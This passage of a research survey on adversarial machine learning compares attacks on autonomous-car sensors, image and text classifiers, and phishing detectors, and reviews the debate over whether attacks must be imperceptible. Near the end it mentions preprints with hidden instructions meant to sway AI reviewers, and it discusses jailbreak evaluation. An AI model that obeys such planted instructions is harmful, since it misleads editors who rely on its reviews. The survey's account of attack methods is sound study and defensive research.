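The benefit depends on how the car combines the reports. Suppose attacks on two sensors each have an independent 0.3 chance of success. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide one, which has a chance of

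0.3² = 0.09.

But fooling either sensor is enough to create a false obstacle, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the two figures change places.

Real systems usually combine sensor data in more complicated ways than voting. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed measurements, from late fusion, which compares finished detections. A late-fusion system might accept an object only if the camera's and LiDAR's bounding boxes overlap enough.

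A system that combines sensors can also depend mostly on one of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar, using recordings from real roads. They disturbed one sensor at a time, with eight kinds of camera disturbance, mostly blur, and three kinds of radar disturbance. Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced accuracy in detecting objects and estimating distance, even with the radar intact, while radar disturbances did much less damage. The researchers attribute this to the models' reliance on the detailed camera picture and to the filtering they apply to the sparse radar points. For systems that depend mostly on LiDAR, *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes how LiDAR spoofing can lead to a missed object and a collision.

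A camera and a LiDAR sensor may also give matching but wrong readings. A single camera shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so false LiDAR points placed along the same line of sight can fit the image. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that keep the two sensors consistent in this way. In 2022, researchers at Duke University made objects seem closer or farther away than they were without being detected (Power Systems Design, 2022). The research suggested that cars might need 3D cameras or data from nearby vehicles as a further check. Stereo cameras are one type of 3D camera, but repeated patterns can mislead them.

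Khan and colleagues also simulated a joint attack on a camera and a LiDAR, using infrared light and false echoes to produce false objects that the system accepted with high confidence. The simulation does not show that the two attacks can be coordinated on a moving car. Only a few of the 48 studies in their survey examined combined sensors, so there is little evidence either way.

Extra sensors help less when they share a weakness or when the system needs all of them. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera corrupted the depth estimate, even though the other lens was clean. Thermal cameras measure something different, but heat sources can make them miss real obstacles or report false ones, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026). LiDAR and radar offer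 little help against the infrared attack on signs because they can detect a sign but generally cannot read the number on it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that cars estimate each sensor's reliability, check whether the sensors agree and give less weight to one that seems faulty. A disagreement between two sensors is not enough to show which is wrong, so the car also needs a safe response, such as slowing down, that does not require knowing which.

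## The settings compared, and whether an attack needs to be invisible

Each row of the table describes a typical attack of its kind, and individual experiments sometimes differ.

| Case | What may change | How the limit is expressed | What the attacker knows | Search method | Sense of "imperceptible" | Measure of success | What most often stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Every pixel value | Brightness levels | The parameters, or those of a substitute | Gradient steps | Undetectable, at least in intention | Wrong or chosen label | Adversarial training, or a target unlike the substitute |
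| Word substitution | Words with listed synonyms | Similarity scores, share of words | Labels and confidence scores | Greedy search | Meaning-preserving | Wrong label | Strict rules about meaning |
| Text encoding | Stored characters | Number of changes | The model's outputs | Random variation and selection | Outside human perception | Wrong label or garbled translation | Cleaning the text first |
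| Stickers and posters | One printed surface | Area and printable colours | A detector's parameters | Gradients averaged over many views | Inconspicuous | Share of frames misread | Distance, angle and the car's memory |
| Road patch | Grey stains on asphalt | Size and darkness | The parameters | Gradient steps in a simulated drive | Inconspicuous | Car leaves its lane | A driver who takes over early |
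| Altered camera feed | Every pixel value | Usually brightness levels | Usually the parameters | Gradient steps | Undetectable, though the driver never sees the feed | Change in steering or route | Lack of access to the car |
| Infrared light on signs | Light the sign reflects | Reach of the laser | Confidence scores | Black-box search | Outside human perception | Share of frames misread | An infrared filter |
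| Pulsed light, repeated patterns, false echoes | What the sensor measures | Equipment and distance | How the sensor works | Often none | Inconspicuous or outside human perception | Wrong picture, distance or object | Daylight, distance or a second sensor |

### One formula, three differences

Most of these attacks fit the general problem of finding a δ in the allowed set that makes the model err. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes the problem for text as a search for an altered input x′ with

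f(x′) ≠ f(x) and G(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where G is a distance that stands in for human judgement. For photographs, G is usually the largest change in any pixel value. For text encoding, it is the number of characters inserted or replaced. A sticker needs a different kind of rule, which allows any printable colour inside a marked area and no change outside it.

The settings differ first in whether their inputs are continuous or discrete. Words are discrete, and so are some inputs with stricter rules, such as malware, which must still run after it is altered, and network traffic, which must remain valid. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, cites two studies of security data in which methods borrowed from work on images produced inputs that could not exist.

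Inputs also differ in how often the model processes them. A text message may get past a filter after one error, but a car's camera takes dozens of pictures of a sign, and a pattern on the sign has to work in many of them. Such a pattern resembles what Vassilev and colleagues call a universal perturbation, a single small change that causes errors on most images. If the car has memory, a long sequence of pictures makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to make the car accept a false one.

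Finally, fooling a model may not fool the system around it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, Facebook's spam detection system. Its first layers block attacks made in bulk, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The verdict combines several layers and isn't immediate. A search like TextFooler's, which needs a confidence score after every edit, would get little useful feedback from such a system.

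### The case for a small budget

If the perturbation budget is small enough that people would give every picture within it the same label, any other label from the model is an error. Nobody has to look at the altered pictures, so researchers can test thousands of them automatically. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be correct to answer "dog".

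According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, Goodfellow and his co-authors used a small budget in their 2014 paper because they wanted a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. A fixed budget also makes defences comparable. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44 to 74 per cent, and these figures can be compared because both refer to changes of up to 8 levels.

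Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay on the state of the field, describe resistance to small perturbations as "necessary" but "not sufficient" for robustness. It is necessary if real attackers can make every small change the test allows, because a model that fails on any change available to attackers is not robust. Someone who uploads an image file can make all those changes, but someone who puts a printed sticker on a road sign cannot control every pixel that a car's camera records. A sign classifier might therefore fail the small-perturbation test and still withstand every sticker.

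The guarantee that the right answer stays the same is also only approximate. The CIFAR-10 labelling study found that some attacked pictures within the budget no longer clearly show the original object. The guarantee is weaker for text. *TaeBench* (2024) found that people still labelled as toxic fewer than 89 per cent of the abusive comments that had been altered to get past toxicity filters. The filters may have been right to label the rest harmless.

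For text, some researchers defend the requirement on practical grounds. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words, so an attack that produces them is unlikely to work on a real system. Logical Hacking (2025) gives a similar reason for developing SCALA, a synonym attack meant to produce natural text. But not every real filter makes such checks. Visible spaces inside spam words worked almost as well as invisible characters against the three phone apps described earlier.

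There is also a scientific reason to study changes that people miss, whether or not a real attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues point out that networks can outperform people on ordinary data and still do no better than random guessing under attack, and they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. The comparison with people works only if people still answer correctly on the altered inputs.

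### The case against requiring invisibility

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed dozens of papers that presented defences against small perturbations as security measures. They objected that few of these papers described a realistic attacker, and they set out five possible rules for what an attacker may submit:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation:* the attacker receives a random input and may make only changes that people cannot detect.
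- *Content-preserving perturbation:* the attacker receives a random input and may change it visibly, as long as it keeps its content.
- *Non-suspicious input:* the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person.
- *Content-constrained input:* the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement or a working virus.
- *Unconstrained input:* the attacker may submit anything at all.

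They found realistic examples of the last four but none that required the first. A subtle change might help an attacker escape blame or go unnoticed for longer. But if no undetectable change worked, the attacker could make a more visible one or start from a different input.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of autonomous cars must prepare for missing signs anyway, since wind can blow them over. The argument is weaker for posters that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because knocking down a sign cannot cause that error. An attacker could put up a counterfeit sign, but human drivers would see it too.

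An invisible change can work against the attacker. Suppose someone alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount while people still read the original one. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will spot the error, so a traditional forgery that also fools the teller may be more useful. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about number plates altered to mislead traffic cameras, whose photographs people may review.

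They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model errs. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten pictures is

ordinary training: 1 − 0.952¹⁰ ≈ 39 per cent
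adversarial training: 1 − 0.873¹⁰ ≈ 74 per cent.

Resistance to small changes does not ensure resistance to large, harmless ones either. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, also by Mądry's group, which was designed to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew random lines across the pictures without using the network's parameters, and typically needed only six queries per picture to cause an error.

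Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give ordinary test errors. In his view, it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy may therefore be worthwhile if attacks are common enough. Suppose that a share p of the pictures are attacked ones, that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets all of these wrong, and that the adversarially trained network gets 45.8 per cent of them right, its score under 20-step PGD. The two networks are then equally accurate overall when

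95.2(1 − p) = 87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p,

which gives a p of about 15 per cent. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer errors. A comparison reproduced by Gilmer and colleagues puts the threshold for another defence at 7.1 per cent. These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful, but one missed attack may cost far more than one ordinary mistake.

Chen and colleagues likewise think researchers have mixed up different purposes. They distinguish using adversarial text in security from using it to evaluate models, explain them and add to their training data, and their objection to requiring invisibility concerns security. Later practice has changed only partly. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses their security tasks but still scores altered texts for similarity, fluency and grammar.

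### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or computed gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike the detector's training data. Vassilev and colleagues, who put the number of uncertain pages at 4,600, report that 100 of them were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising a perturbation.

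This evidence can miss successful attacks. An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed, so it is especially likely to omit undetectable perturbations. The phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excluded any that the detector had confidently misclassified, which is the error a good optimised attack would cause. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

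Their argument about effort and money does not depend on those records. They expect attackers to choose the method that works with the least effort and money, and think researchers measure both badly. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method, even though it used more queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

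*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also judges gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders usually cannot see the model's parameters or send it test queries, and the measurements the model uses depend on each other, which limits what an attacker can change.

### Who would be looking, and when

Whether an attack needs to be invisible depends on who sees the altered input and whether that person can still prevent the harm.

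| Case | Who might look | When | What the attacker must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture sent to a filter | Other users or a moderator | Usually after the filter decides | Losing the content |
| Abusive comment | Readers and moderators | After it gets through | Losing the abusive meaning |
| Spam or phishing | The recipient | Before replying or entering a password | Looking suspicious |
| Sign or poster | Drivers and road crews | Possibly for days | Removal or a report |
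| Road patch | The driver | Seconds before the car drifts | An early takeover |
| Altered camera feed | Usually nobody, perhaps a remote operator | During the drive | Checks for tampering |
| Light aimed at a sign or sensor | Drivers and bystanders | During the attack | Drawing attention to the equipment |

Someone who opens a phishing page has a reason to inspect it and time to leave. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of visible changes to such pages. They altered phishing pages in four ways, kept versions that evaded their own detector, and recruited 470 people to judge screenshots. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw evasive ones, and both groups also saw genuine pages.

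| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four visible changes made no significant difference to how suspicious people found the pages. People gave 89 explanations for their verdicts on pages with a new background, and only three mentioned the background. Spelling mistakes changed far less of the page but made people more suspicious, so the size of a change was a poor guide to how suspicious it looked. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so people browsing normally would probably notice less.

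Even the spelling mistakes might be worth making. The detector missed 2 per cent of ordinary phishing pages, and these fooled 49 per cent of viewers. An ordinary page therefore had a chance of about

0.02 × 0.49 ≈ 1 per cent

of both getting through and deceiving a viewer. A misspelt page that got through would deceive 15 per cent. The attacker would gain from the mistakes if more than about 7 per cent of misspelt pages evaded the detector.

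The driver approaching a road patch can also prevent the harm, but has only a few seconds to become suspicious. Hundreds of people may pass a sign with stickers on it before the intended car arrives, and any of them could report it.

Hidden instructions in research papers are a better example of an attack that needs concealment. Editors and human reviewers read the same document as the AI reviewer, and an author who visibly demanded a good review would risk rejection. The 18 preprints with such instructions were discovered seven years after Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case that required indistinguishability. The preprints do not quite meet the definition of such a case, because their authors chose the starting document, but those authors did need people to see an ordinary paper.

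### How researchers define the threat now

Vassilev and colleagues define an evasion attack by its effect on the model's answer. They describe the perturbation as "often" minimal, so stealth is common but not essential. Their real-world cases include the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. To claim unemployment benefits, people used deepfakes, pictures of others, or masks that a guard would have noticed immediately if one had been watching.

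Rando and colleagues explain why the pixel budget has no obvious counterpart for large language models. An image classifier's right answer depends on the picture, so researchers have to keep the altered picture close to the original. A language model should refuse to produce certain harmful text whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any input. Allowing any input is closer to what an attacker can do, but it removes the fixed limit that made defences comparable.

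It also makes success harder to measure. Researchers must decide whether each answer is harmful, and often use another language model as the judge. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does could score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers. Some successes mean little, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce little progress, and note that even the simpler problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

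Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test between these extremes. Researchers would collect families of changes that preserve content, leave some out of a model's training and measure how well the model performs on those. The text-message spam experiment did this by testing a filter on look-alike characters that were not in the filter's training data. The score depends on which families the researchers leave out, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who invents a new one.
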